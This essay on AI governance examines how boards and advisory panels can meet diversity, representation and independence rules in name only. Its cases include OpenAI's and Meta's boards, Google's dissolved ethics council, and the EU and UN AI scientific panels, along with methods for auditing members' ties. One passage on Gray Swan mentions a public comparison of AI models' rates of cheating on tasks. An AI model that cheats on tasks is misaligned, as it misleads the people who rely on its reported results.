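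In October 2025, women held 38.2% of non-executive seats at Europe's largest listed companies, close to the 40% target and up from 34.8% three years earlier, according to EIGE, the EU's gender equality institute. Nine countries had reached 40%, but the share was below 20% in Bulgaria, Estonia, Cyprus, Hungary and Malta. In Spain, 28 of the 35 companies in the main share index already met the target (IESE Insight).

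Binding quotas seem to have sped up the rise in women's share of board seats. In countries with binding quotas, the share rose from 10.6% in 2010 to 39.6% in 2024, according to Slaughter and May's *The EU's Gender Balance Directive*. In countries with softer measures, it rose from 12.4% to 33.8%. Countries with neither reached only 17% (EUbusiness). Quotas probably don't explain the whole difference, because governments that adopt them probably already face more public demand for women on boards.

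A company can miss the target without breaking the law. In Ireland, it must then follow stricter rules for choosing candidates and report more to its shareholders and the government, as Mondaq's *Gender Balance Requirements For The Boards Of EU-listed Irish Companies* explains. These requirements suit the aim of fair access because they direct attention to how companies choose candidates. Irish companies listed only in New York or London are exempt.

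Seat counts are also a poor measure of who has influence on a board. In 2021 women held 30.6% of board seats at the EU's largest listed companies but chaired only 8.5% of the boards. A company can also choose to count only non-executive directors, and so meet the target while men hold every management post.

### Adding seats without replacing anyone

Suppose a board of five men has to include women. It can add two seats and fill them with women, who then hold 2 of 7 seats, without removing any incumbent. The table compares this with other responses. Its last column shows how many incumbents can side with the newcomers before the remaining incumbents lose their majority.

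| Response | Women | Votes needed to pass a motion | Incumbents on the board | Incumbents who can defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Add two women | 2 of 7 (29%) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Replace two men | 2 of 5 (40%) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Add three women | 3 of 8 (38%) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Add four women | 4 of 9 (44%) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

After the board adds two women, the incumbents can still outvote them, even if one incumbent sides with the newcomers. The weakness is that adding members leaves the existing majority in place, which would also be true if the newcomers were men.

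Whether the board of seven complies depends on the rule. It would have failed in California, which required at least three women on any board of six or more. California let companies enlarge their boards to comply, so this one could have added a woman, for a total of eight members. To meet a strict 40% quota the same way, it would have to add two women, for a total of nine. Luxembourg requires the number of directors closest to 33%, which is two on a board of seven, according to Mondaq's *The Clock Is Ticking On Gender Representation For Luxembourg-Listed Company Boards*.

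Adding board seats works for a rule meant to widen access to directorships, since two women gain seats and nobody loses one. It works only partly for a rule meant to make the board's judgment less uniform, because the new directors join the discussion but the old majority still decides. Adding seats counts as gaming only if the rule was meant to change who decides and the company could have replaced a sitting director instead.

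Boards in the United States became more diverse largely by expanding and by nominating more women, according to Columbia Business School, which calls the expansion a one-time boost. A board cannot keep growing, and once it stops, its make-up changes slowly if few directors leave, however diverse the new recruits are. Norwegian boards did not grow under the quota, so their companies must have replaced men with women.

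### Why so many boards had exactly two women

In *Diversity Thresholds* (2019), Chang, Milkman and colleagues suspected that American companies added women to their boards until they matched their peers and then stopped. In 2013 the average board in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and small listed companies, had 1.36 women, so a board needed two to be above average. If companies cared mainly about avoiding criticism, an unusually large number of boards should have had exactly two.

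Chang and colleagues estimated how many such boards chance would produce by randomly reassigning the directors of 1,441 companies to boards 10,000 times. Each board kept its size and each director kept the same number of seats. The simulation shows what boards would look like if sex played no part in which existing directors sat on which boards.

Real boards had exactly two women 12% more often than the simulated ones. Among the 500 largest companies, which get the most press attention, the figure was 45%, and boards without any women were 45% rarer than expected. Boards with one woman, or with three or more, were about as common as chance predicted. Chang and colleagues repeated the exercise with traits that nobody scrutinizes, such as an age ending in a certain digit, and found no clustering.

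The pattern also moved with the average number of women per board. In 2002 and 2003, when that average was below one, a disproportionate number of boards had exactly one woman. From 2005, after the average had passed one, a disproportionate number had exactly two, which Chang and colleagues call "twokenism".

An analysis of 9,989 appointments between 2004 and 2013 found that once a board had two women, the chance that its next new director was a woman dropped by about 4 percentage points, and by about 9 points among the 500 largest companies. Women made up only 16.5% of all new directors, so these are large drops.

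In an online experiment, 479 people chose one of three qualified candidates, only one of them a woman, as a new director for an imaginary board of ten. The woman was chosen by 50% of participants when the board had one woman, 36% when it had two, and 35% when it had three. Someone choosing at random would pick her 33% of the time, so participants seem to have stopped favoring women once the board had two, rather than turned against them. The participants were not directors, and parts of this result were only marginally significant.

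The study has other limits. The clustering came mostly from larger boards, and the data on real companies do not show why any of them stopped at two, so a single board with two women is not evidence of gaming. American companies also faced only public pressure in 2013, not a legal quota. *Wie Frauen mehr Kontrolle übernehmen sollen* (Martinek, 2026) reports that women held 31.7% of the seats in Austria when the legal quota there rose from 30% to 40% in mid-2026. An average can hide a lot of variation, but we would expect a figure like this if many companies stopped at the legal minimum.

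### Does a minority need three members to be heard?

Chang and colleagues found their result worrying because other research suggests that boards benefit from having women only once they have at least three. The idea goes back to Rosabeth Moss Kanter's *Men and Women of the Corporation* (1977), which described how the few women in a company's sales force attracted constant attention and were treated as representatives of women in general.

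A *token member* is someone chosen to satisfy a count who has little chance of affecting decisions. The only woman on a board is not necessarily a token, since she may chair it. But colleagues may treat her opinion as "the woman's view", and she may hesitate to raise a subject that would reinforce that impression.

Konrad, Kramer and Erkut (2008) interviewed women directors, chief executives and company secretaries at large American companies for *Critical Mass*. They concluded that a lone woman on a board often struggled to be heard, that two women did better, and that women's presence became normal once there were three. Torchia, Calabrò and Huse (2011) surveyed 317 Norwegian companies and found that those with at least three women directors reported more organizational innovation.

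Both studies rely on what people said about their own boards. Companies with three women directors also tend to differ in size and outlook, which could explain part of their innovation. A fixed number, unlike the proportions Kanter wrote about, makes little sense across boards of different sizes, because three women are a majority on a board of five but a small minority on a board of fourteen.

Experiments on conformity suggest that fewer than three may be enough. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. Many went along with the group, but far fewer did so if one other person gave the right answer. By this logic, a director who doubts a release needs only one colleague, of either sex, who shares the doubt. Three is a reasonable rule of thumb for a board of ordinary size, but the evidence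 does not establish it as a threshold.

There is better evidence that changing who sits on a board can change what the company does. *A Female Style in Corporate Leadership?* (Matsa and Miller, 2013) compared Norwegian companies under the gender quota with similar companies elsewhere in the Nordic region. The Norwegian companies laid off fewer workers, which reduced their short-term profits. The women who joined these boards may have cared more about employees, or they may have expected demand to recover. Their sex may not be the reason, since they were also new to their boards and often younger.

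*Beyond tokenism* lists studies that link women directors to less securities fraud, closer monitoring of managers and higher profits. The monitoring study, by Adams and Ferreira (2009), also found that women attended more meetings and that chief executives at companies with more women directors were more likely to lose their jobs after poor results. On average, however, these companies performed slightly worse, perhaps because some boards already monitored enough. Because a safety committee needs to monitor managers closely, the monitoring findings are more encouraging for it than the mixed results on profit.

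### OpenAI's boards and Meta's advisers

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, the only women on OpenAI's board, left it in November 2023. The new board consisted of three white men: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and the economist Larry Summers. Taylor promised to build a "qualified, diverse Board" with experience in technology, safety and policy. In December, two members of Congress, Emanuel Cleaver and Barbara Lee, urged OpenAI to make its board more diverse.

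| Nonprofit's board | Directors | Women | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| After Altman's return as chief executive | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| March 2024 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| June 2026 | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| After Christiano's appointment, September 2026 | 11 | 2 | 18% |

In March 2024 OpenAI added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo to its board, and Altman rejoined. All three incumbents stayed, so OpenAI corrected the count by adding seats. Because the board had been so small, the four who joined outnumbered the incumbents, unlike in the example of five men.

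The new directors did not fill the gap in safety expertise implied by Taylor's promise. Desmond-Hellmann is a cancer doctor who had run the Gates Foundation, Seligman is a lawyer and former Sony executive, and Simo ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Zico Kolter, the board's first AI safety specialist, joined that August.

Simo later left the board for a management job at OpenAI, and all six people who have joined since March 2024 are men. They have made the board more diverse in other ways. Adebayo Ogunlesi was born in Nigeria, David Vélez was born in Colombia, and Paul Nakasone brought security experience. Christiano's appointment lowered the share of women from 20% to 18%, but it probably added more difference of opinion about safety than any other appointment because of his public estimates of the risk from AI.

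Taylor's promise did not define "diverse" or set a number, so OpenAI can claim to have kept it by pointing to its directors' varied careers. The board of March 2024 would have met California's old requirement of three women, but the board of late 2026 would not. That law never applied to OpenAI because its shares were not listed, and listing them would not revive the law or Nasdaq's rule.

Meta's advisory group of May 2024 was uniform in more respects. Its members were Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, Tobi Lütke of the online shopping company Shopify, Nat Friedman, who had run the software platform GitHub, and the investor Charlie Songhurst. Journalists pointed out that all four were white men. They also had similar careers, so replacing two of them with women who had founded technology companies would have improved the gender balance but added little new knowledge. This was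 not gaming, because Meta had not promised any kind of diversity and the group's role was to advise on products.

### Google's external council

Google did more than either company to seek out people who disagreed with one another. On 26 March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would advise on hard questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google said the members would offer diverse perspectives.

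The eight members included a privacy economist, a philosopher, a mathematician, two computer scientists and a former diplomat. The other two were Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Three members were women, and James is Black. The council was more varied by sex, ethnicity or discipline than most panels in the industry.

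The economist, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew within days. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James, citing her opposition to legal protections for transgender people and her positions on immigration. They argued that AI systems already work badly for some of the people whose rights she opposed, and that giving her a seat would present her views as a legitimate basis for Google's decisions. According to the petition, a defender of the appointment had justified it as "diversity of thought", which the signatories called a "weaponization of the language of diversity". Critics also objected to Gibbens, because employees had protested against Google's work on a military drone project the year before.

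Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. The company said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. James wrote in the *Washington Post* that she had wanted to help make AI more responsible and had faced hostility.

There is a good case for including dissenting political views. People of all political persuasions use Google's products, and advisers with the same politics may overlook objections that half the public would raise. A council with a prominent conservative might also have earned some trust from legislators who suspected Google of bias. The council could only advise, so James could not have imposed her views on anyone.

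The employees could reply that a company can hear conservative objections without giving the person who makes them a seat, and that membership gives a person standing even without a vote. They could also say that the dispute was about more than opinion, because James opposed protections for people whom the council's advice would affect. The dispute also raises the question of whether those people should have been represented on the council.

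Google probably chose members whose disagreements had too little to do with the council's work. On face recognition, for example, the council needed people who would let the police use it and people who would ban it, and they all needed to understand how it fails. James was not known for work on AI. A conservative scholar of surveillance law might have provided the same political balance and more relevant knowledge, although some employees might have objected to that person too.

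Limiting how many members of Google's council could come from one political party would not have solved this, because several members came from outside the United States, and two Americans from opposing parties can easily agree about face recognition. American law sets such a limit for commissioners on several federal agencies, and the planned editorial board for CNN and CBS News has a similar one.

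## Representation and who may speak for the people affected

Google could have responded to its employees by offering a transgender person a seat on its council. That person might or might not have represented anyone else, depending on how representation is defined. A company that promises to include the people its products affect can usually choose the definition that is easiest to meet.

### Four senses of representation

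The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* defines representing people as to "make present again", a definition it takes from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. In 1967 Pitkin distinguished several ways to represent a group. The group can authorize someone to speak for it, for example by electing her, and can hold her to account afterwards. She can resemble the group, which is *descriptive representation*, or act in its interests, which is *substantive representation*. The encyclopedia also lists *symbolic representation*, in which someone stands for a group because people accept her as its symbol.

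An AI developer might pick a nurse for its health panel because nurses will have to use its products. The table compares this nurse with a delegate elected by the members of a nurses' union.

| Sense | Nurse picked by the company | Delegate elected by the union |
|---|---|---|
| The group authorized her | No | Yes, if the union speaks for most nurses |
| She answers to the group | No, only the company can replace her | Yes, at the next election |
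| She resembles the group | In occupation | Less, if she is now a full-time official |
| She acts for the group | Depends on what she does | Depends on what she does |

We can be sure only that the first nurse resembles other nurses. She may defend their interests better than the delegate would, but if she doesn't, they can do nothing about it. The company can also choose from a very large pool of nurses, including many who already like its software. In the model of selecting agreeable members, selection had a stronger effect when the pool was larger, so a rule that requires only resemblance is especially easy to game.

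Resemblance between representatives and the people they speak for has some value of its own. A nurse knows what happens on a night shift when an alarm sounds too often, and other nurses may tell her things they would not tell an engineer. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argued in 1999 that resemblance helps most where a group distrusts those in charge or has not formed clear views on a subject. Both conditions are common with AI, and firm instructions are of little use to a delegate on a question her members have never discussed.

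Some groups also cannot authorize a representative. Young children and people in a mental health crisis cannot hold an election, so somebody has to act for them without one. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* notes that unelected representatives lack both the prior authorization and the later accountability that elections are supposed to provide. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, suggests treating representation as a claim that somebody makes to an audience. A developer that announces a panel is making such a claim, mostly to the press and regulators. The people the panel supposedly represents may never hear the claim, and so never get the chance to reject it.

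### OpenAI's nonprofit commission

In April 2025, while OpenAI still planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business, it convened a commission to advise on the nonprofit's charitable work. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem* lists four advisers: the labor and civil rights activist Dolores Huerta, the former media executive Monica Lozano, the health philanthropist Robert Ross and the political adviser Jack Oliver. Daniel Zingale, who had advised three governors of California, coordinated the group. According to Fortune's *OpenAI taps high profile advisors for its nonprofit* (2025), the company wanted the commission partly to signal that the nonprofit was not going away.

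Huerta co-founded a farm workers' union and has a strong claim to have acted for poor workers for decades. But OpenAI chose her for this post, and no union or community group could remove her. Her presence was closest to symbolic representation, which also made it useful to a company that needed public support in California.

OpenAI said the commission's task was to "gather learnings and feedback from a wide range of stakeholders", and its board thanked the community leaders and frontline practitioners who took part. A panel can learn what people need through such consultation, but this does not authorize it to speak for them, and its members still decide which comments reach the final report.

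*Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano and colleagues, July 2025) urged OpenAI's nonprofit to strengthen its independence and its commitment to safety, and proposed a "Philanthropy Corps" of OpenAI researchers and others to help charities use AI. The commission also wanted a nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI because the technology was "too consequential" for a corporation alone, as Fast Company Middle East reported. OpenAI had already agreed to this in May, so the commission can't take much credit for that decision. But OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups within days of the report.

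The recommendations did not bind OpenAI, but Newsday pointed out that people could use them to judge the company whether or not it adopted them. This is an advantage over the advice of OpenAI's well-being council, which is confidential.

### Equal seats at the Partnership on AI

Several large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to discuss good practice with researchers and campaigners. They promised a board with equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate directors. The non-corporate category was loose enough that its first directors included both Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit, so he fit the wording, but he was not an outsider to AI development.

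By 2020 the Partnership had more than 100 member organizations, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). One of them, the digital rights group Access Now, left in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that there was "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and that the Partnership had not changed the attitudes of its member companies. It also doubted that the Partnership would ever support a ban on facial recognition.

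The frustration comes partly from the equal split of votes. If six company directors and six others vote as blocs, neither side can pass a motion, but each can block one. This favors whichever side is content with the status quo. A company can keep selling facial recognition without a resolution from the Partnership, but a group that wants a ban needs one. An equal split therefore gives the companies most of what they would get from a majority.

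The companies might reply that they would leave any forum where campaigners could outvote them, and that a forum without them could achieve little. Access Now's letter is also one group's account, and many other groups stayed. The people scanned by facial recognition cameras did not elect Access Now. It claims to speak for them on the grounds that it acts in their interests, but they have no formal way to correct it if it gets those interests wrong.

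### Regions on Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, chose four co-chairs for its Oversight Board and worked with them to pick 16 more members. Between them, the first 20 members had lived in over 27 countries and spoke at least 29 languages, according to Facebook's *Welcoming the Oversight Board* (2020). Under the board's charter (Oversight Board, 2023), a committee of the board selects later candidates. The Oversight Board announced that Meta would withdraw from selection once the first members' terms ended. The board settled on 26 members, although Facebook's *Oversight Board Membership Selection Process* (2019) had set a goal of 40.

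The board's rules divide the world into seven regions, and each case panel must include at least one member from the region the case concerns. A panel normally has five members, so the other four can outvote a lone regional member. The regions are broad. Central and South Asia contains roughly a quarter of humanity, and a lawyer from Delhi may have little in common with a Tamil shopkeeper in Sri Lanka whose post Meta has deleted.

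The regional rule is therefore a weak way to represent users. It is better at giving the board knowledge of languages and politics, which is closer to what the company promised. Facebook conceded in 2019 that a board of limited size could not represent every aspect of diversity, and said members would be able to consult outside experts for local context. Users gained more direct influence from their right to appeal, which lets them put their own case without relying on a member who resembles them.

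### Experts whom agencies labelled as representatives

The US Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972, partly because it worried that special interests had too much influence over federal agencies. The Act requires each advisory committee to be "fairly balanced" in its members' points of view and in the functions it performs. It sets no quotas, and courts have given agencies broad discretion over what counts as balance.

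Members from outside government mostly serve as either *special government employees* or *representatives*. Special government employees give the government their own best judgment. Conflict-of-interest law generally bars them from working on matters that would directly and predictably affect their finances, unless they have a waiver. Representatives speak for an interest group, such as an industry or consumers. The conflict rules do not cover representatives, who are not expected to be neutral about their group's interests, such as a trade union's interest in wages.

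The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies had blurred this distinction. Its report *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) examined nine departments and agencies, at a time when about 62,000 people sat on some 950 committees. It found that the Departments of Agriculture, Energy and the Interior had appointed most or all of their committee members as representatives, even when the departments wanted independent advice. Some of these members supposedly represented a field of expertise.

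A toxicologist who earns consulting fees from a pesticide maker must disclose them if the department appoints her as a special government employee, but nobody reviews them if it appoints her as a representative of toxicology. Toxicology is not a group with interests to defend, so calling her a representative removes the review without representing anyone.

The GAO's report is evidence of a loophole rather than of biased advice, because the GAO did not judge whether any member had a conflict. It described the appointments as a long-standing practice and blamed them partly on unclear guidance. They still come close to gaming as defined earlier, because they defeated the purpose of the conflict rules while a proper category was available. The GAO also found that only the Environmental Protection Agency consistently collected and used information about candidates' points of view, which the other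 agencies would have needed to balance opinions on their panels.

The Office of Government Ethics agreed that agencies should not appoint members to represent an expertise, but denied that its guidance was at fault. In July 2004 it sent ethics officials a memorandum on the two categories, *SGEs and Representatives on Federal Advisory Committees* (Glynn 2004). Four years later the GAO was still discussing with Congress how changes to the Act could better protect independence and balance. CSPI's *Twisted Advice* found that many committees still included people with significant financial conflicts. Congress has not replaced the "fairly balanced" standard with a more precise one, so most of the change has come through guidance.

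AI developers could use the distinction between representatives and experts for their own panels. If a company calls a member a representative, it should name the group she represents and explain how that group chose her. Otherwise, it should treat her as an expert and check her for conflicts of interest like any other expert.

### Who sits on the EU and UN panels

The European Union keeps experts and interest groups in separate bodies. Its scientific panel on AI helps enforce the AI Act and can formally alert regulators to dangerous models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* describes a separate Advisory Forum that includes companies and civil society. The United Nations also has a scientific panel, which writes yearly assessments and has no regulatory power. Both panels have published membership rules, so readers can compare the rules with the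 people appointed.

| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60, the maximum | 40 |
| Rule on nationality | One to three from each EU or EEA country, if qualified people apply; at least four-fifths from these countries | No more than two of any nationality |
| Actual nationalities | 49 from EU or EEA countries, 11 others | 37 countries; two members each from China, Germany and the US |
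| Rule on sex | Preference for the underrepresented sex between equally qualified candidates | Balance, with no number |
| Actual numbers | No figure in the published list | 19 women, 21 men |
| Job at an AI provider | Barred during the term | Allowed |
| Declarations of interest | Public | Required, but unpublished as of July 2026 |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets the rules for the EU's AI scientific panel, and the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the members. All 27 member states have at least one national on the panel. Liechtenstein is the only EEA country without one, which the rules permit if nobody suitable applied. The panel has 49 members from the EU and EEA, one more than the minimum of 48.

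The EU's independence rule bars experts from working for an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, but only during their term. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, could therefore join without the three-year wait that the New York Stock Exchange imposes. The rule also covers an expert's own contracts but does not mention an employer's. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, one of the organizations in OpenAI's assessment pilot. Neither tie breaks the rule, and both men bring knowledge that few people without such ties would have. Outsiders can check the published declarations for such interests, and the AI Office can dismiss an expert who fails to declare one.

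The UN's conflict-of-interest rules are looser. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all conflicts but excludes only UN employees. Civil society groups had asked the UN to exclude people with industry backing, according to CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design*. The UN's *Panel Members* lists staff of Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta, Salesforce and the Russian bank Sberbank. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ukraine objected to the Sberbank manager when the Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2.

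António Guterres, the UN's secretary-general, described the panel's members as "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to the United Nations transcript. But five of the forty are company employees, and serving in a personal capacity does not change who pays their salaries. The panel had over 2,600 applicants, so candidates without such jobs must have been available. However, the Assembly also wanted outstanding expertise, and five members cannot control a report. Guterres's description was inaccurate, but it would be an exaggeration to say that the UN gamed its rule.

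Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) called for published declarations and rules on recusal in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, but stressed that the missing declarations were not evidence of capture. They also noted that the UN panel had named its donors, three governments and the Omidyar Network Fund, without giving amounts or conditions. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest in September, after an investigation of the panel's links to donors who had also financed AI companies.

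Nationality is only a rough guide to whose experience reaches the UN panel. At least seven members hold posts in the United States, although only two count as American. The Iranian member teaches at Carnegie Mellon, the Senegalese member at Princeton and the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. They may know their home countries well and be freer to criticize their governments, but they do not live with the AI systems that people use there. Tech Policy Press' *UN launches AI panel and dialogue but questions linger* warned that the limit of two members per nationality could exclude excellent candidates. That concern is less serious than it sounded, since American universities still supply a good part of the panel.

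### Choosing members by lot

Many governments have chosen the members of *citizens' assemblies*, in which members of the public hear evidence and make recommendations, by lottery. Organizers usually invite thousands of people, ask those who volunteer a few questions about themselves, and then draw from them a panel that matches the population in traits such as age and education.

The last step, choosing the panel from the volunteers, is hard because volunteers are not typical of the population. Suppose 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for a panel of ten, and matching the population requires four graduates and six non-graduates. Each graduate then has a 5% chance of a seat and each non-graduate a 30% chance. No method can meet these quotas and also give every volunteer the same 10% chance.

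Some inequality is avoidable, though, and *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan and colleagues, 2021) shows how to remove it. The algorithm looks for panels that meet every quota and assigns each a probability, so as to raise the lowest individual chance of selection as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. A single random draw then picks the whole panel.

In an invented example, twenty people volunteer: nine women with degrees, one woman without, nine men without degrees and one man with. A panel of two must have one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Of the 82 possible panels, 81 pair a female graduate with a male non-graduate. The other pairs the female non-graduate with the male graduate.

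| Method | Chance for each of the 18 in the large groups | Chance for the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Every valid panel equally likely | 11.0% | 1.2% |
| Last panel given a 10% probability, the other 81 sharing 90% | 10% | 10% |

Real pools allow too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm generates panels as it needs them. Flanigan and colleagues tested it on data from ten assemblies and found that it gave people much more equal chances of selection than an earlier method did. Organizers had already used it for more than 40 assemblies.

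Volunteers may be unrepresentative of the population even if each has an equal chance of selection. Often only a few percent of those invited respond. An organizer might write to 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 have strong opinions about AI. If 8% of these and 2% of the rest reply, each group supplies 160 volunteers. People with strong opinions then make up half the pool but only a fifth of those invited, and quotas for age, sex and education may do nothing to correct this.

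The organizer can add a quota for opinions, as Climate Assembly UK did for concern about climate change. A panel of 40 would then have eight people with strong opinions and 32 others. Volunteers with strong opinions would have a 5% chance of selection and the others a 20% chance, so the panel would be more typical, but the organizer would be treating volunteers less equally. Pay and childcare also help by persuading more people to reply. But no quota can correct for a trait that nobody asked about, such as trust in the company.

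In Pitkin's terms, a panel chosen by lot resembles the public but has no mandate from it and does not answer to it. Its members also have no reason to please the company to win another term. But the company may still write the question, choose who speaks to the panel, and ignore its answer. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people in four countries to discuss how AI chatbots should behave, but Meta still made the decisions.

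### What lay members can judge

One objection to lay members is that they do not understand the technology. Even after a weekend of lectures, a bus driver cannot tell whether a test of a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses was sound, so she has to trust whoever briefs her. If the company does the briefing, a lay panel may be easier to steer than a panel of experts, and its approval may impress the public more.

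The usual reply is that many decisions about AI are only partly technical. Measuring how often OpenAI's software mistakes minors for adults, for example, takes expertise. Deciding whether the error rate is low enough for an adult mode requires weighing what adults gain against what teenagers may suffer, and engineers have no special authority on that. Juries already evaluate expert evidence they could not have produced, with help from witnesses on both sides.

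This reply is convincing when the two questions can be separated and the company's opponents can also choose speakers. It is weaker when the facts are in dispute, or when managers must decide within days about a model they cannot describe in public. A lay panel is therefore better suited to setting standing policies, such as what a chatbot may discuss with teenagers, than to approving a particular release. Even then, it needs independent experts to tell it when a reassuring result comes from a poor test.

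## Checking a panel's composition from records

Anyone judging a lay panel has to look into the experts who brief it as well as its members. Filings, court records and biographies show where people work and some of what they own, but rarely why the company picked them.

A records check has six steps and works for a board committee, a trust or an advisory panel. The documents differ greatly between a listed company, a private company and a panel known only from an announcement.

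| Step | Listed company | Private company | Informal panel | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the stated aim | Prospectus, committee charters | Corporate charter, agreements with regulators | Launch announcement | Aims that nobody published |
| 2. Turn it into observable attributes | Exchange rules, governance guidelines | Published definitions, if any | The announcement's wording | How the board applies a definition |
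| 3. Collect members' jobs, holdings, clients and grants | Proxy statement, directors' share filings | Biographies, court records | CVs, funding statements in papers, grant databases | Private shareholdings, consulting clients |
| 4. Map their ties | Large shareholders, deals with directors above $120,000 | Funding announcements, customer profiles | The sponsoring company's records | Friendships, sizes of contracts |
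| 5. Find out who chose them | Proxy statement, charter | Charter, where the state publishes it | The announcement, if it explains | Rejected candidates, informal vetoes |
| 6. Compare them with the qualified pool | Publications, public statements | The same | The same | Who declined an invitation |

The proxy statement, which an American listed company sends its shareholders before the annual vote, is the most informative of these sources. It lists each director's jobs over the past five years, shareholding and seats on the boards of other listed companies. It also identifies the type of person or firm that recommended a new candidate, such as the chief executive, a shareholder or a search firm. But the disclosure rules for proxy statements concern directors and executives, so Anthropic's trustees do not have to list their consulting clients in one.

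### From a stated aim to a list of facts

If a panel is meant to keep commercial pressure out of release decisions, for example, an outsider can look up whether its members hold shares in the developer, its suppliers or its rivals, or receive income from any of them. The outsider can also look up members' research grants, recent jobs, and stakes in funds that have invested in the developer.

It helps to write this list before reading the members' biographies, because a critic who reads them first can always find some tie to object to. The company can likewise always name a tie that its members lack. If the company never stated an aim, the outsider can try two or three plausible ones and report the result for each.

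Each finding also needs a note on how certain it is. Not For Private Gain did this in September 2026, when it checked 20 commitments OpenAI had made to the attorneys general. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight more, mostly because nothing public suggested otherwise. Three were potentially noncompliant, including the promise of an independent majority on the company's board. Two were not yet due and one was partly met. The last was uncertain because OpenAI had not confirmed that its three committees of independent directors existed, or said who sat on them.

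After almost a year, a group of lawyers and campaigners who follow OpenAI closely could confirm only a quarter of the commitments. For an advisory panel that no agreement covers, the share would probably be lower.

### Mapping the ties

To map ties, an outsider lists every organization that pays a member, funds the member's research or is partly owned by the member. The outsider then lists the company's investors, suppliers, large customers and executives, along with the executives' private investments and charities. Any name on both lists is a tie. Some of the best evidence is public, such as the customer profiles on OpenAI's website.

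Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, is also co-founder and chief scientist of Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models. He has no seat on OpenAI's board and looks like the company's most independent overseer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that an OpenAI model had the lowest rate of cheating on tasks in Gray Swan's public comparison. Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, whose chip sales depend on AI developers' growth.

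An outsider can use this information to ask specific questions, such as whether OpenAI buys anything from Gray Swan and whether Kolter takes part when the committee considers test results from his own firm. None of it shows that Kolter is biased, and his work is part of what qualifies him for the committee.

A map also needs a rule for where to stop. If a member has ties to ten organizations, and each has ties to fifty others, as many as 500 organizations lie two steps away, and some of them will do business with any large developer. A sensible rule is to keep a tie if the panel's decisions could noticeably change its value to the member. That rule would include Adam D'Angelo's shares in Cerebras, which sells computing power to OpenAI, but probably not a colleague's old research grant from OpenAI.

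Biographies reveal some social ties, as Hwang and Kim's study showed, but nobody could have learned from public records that James Craigie took holidays with an executive.

Records of who chose the members are even less complete. A charter or prospectus sets out formal powers, such as the nominating committee's veto over Anthropic's seventh director, but not who suggested a name or whom the company considered and turned down. A developer could fill in some of this without embarrassing anyone by publishing how many candidates it interviewed, how many declined and why it rejected the rest.

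### How often people leave interests out

Much of the information about members' interests comes from the members themselves. The best evidence on how far to trust it comes from medicine. Drug and device makers must report their payments to American doctors in a government database called Open Payments, so researchers can compare doctors' own declarations with the companies' reports.

Nguyen, Joly-Chevrier and colleagues (2023), in *Financial Disclosures Reported by Industry Among Authors*, studied doctors who wrote treatment guidelines for American eye specialists. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* covers researchers who wrote 56 studies of a surgical implant that became the subject of many lawsuits. Bovonratwet, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Contemporary Analysis of Inconsistencies Between Physician-reported Disclosures at the AAOS Annual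 Meeting*, studied first and last authors of presentations at a 2019 meeting of orthopedic surgeons. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* covers gastrointestinal surgeons' meetings in 2023 and 2024 and counts only payments above a significance threshold.

| Study | Doctors compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 149 who declared no interests | 81 (54%) had received payments |
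| Pelvic mesh study | 182 who declared no conflict | 101 (55%) had received more than $100 |
| Bovonratwet and colleagues | 1,380 presenting authors | 482 (35%) had a declaration that did not match |
| SAGES study | 165 with significant payments | 82 (50%) had declared nothing |

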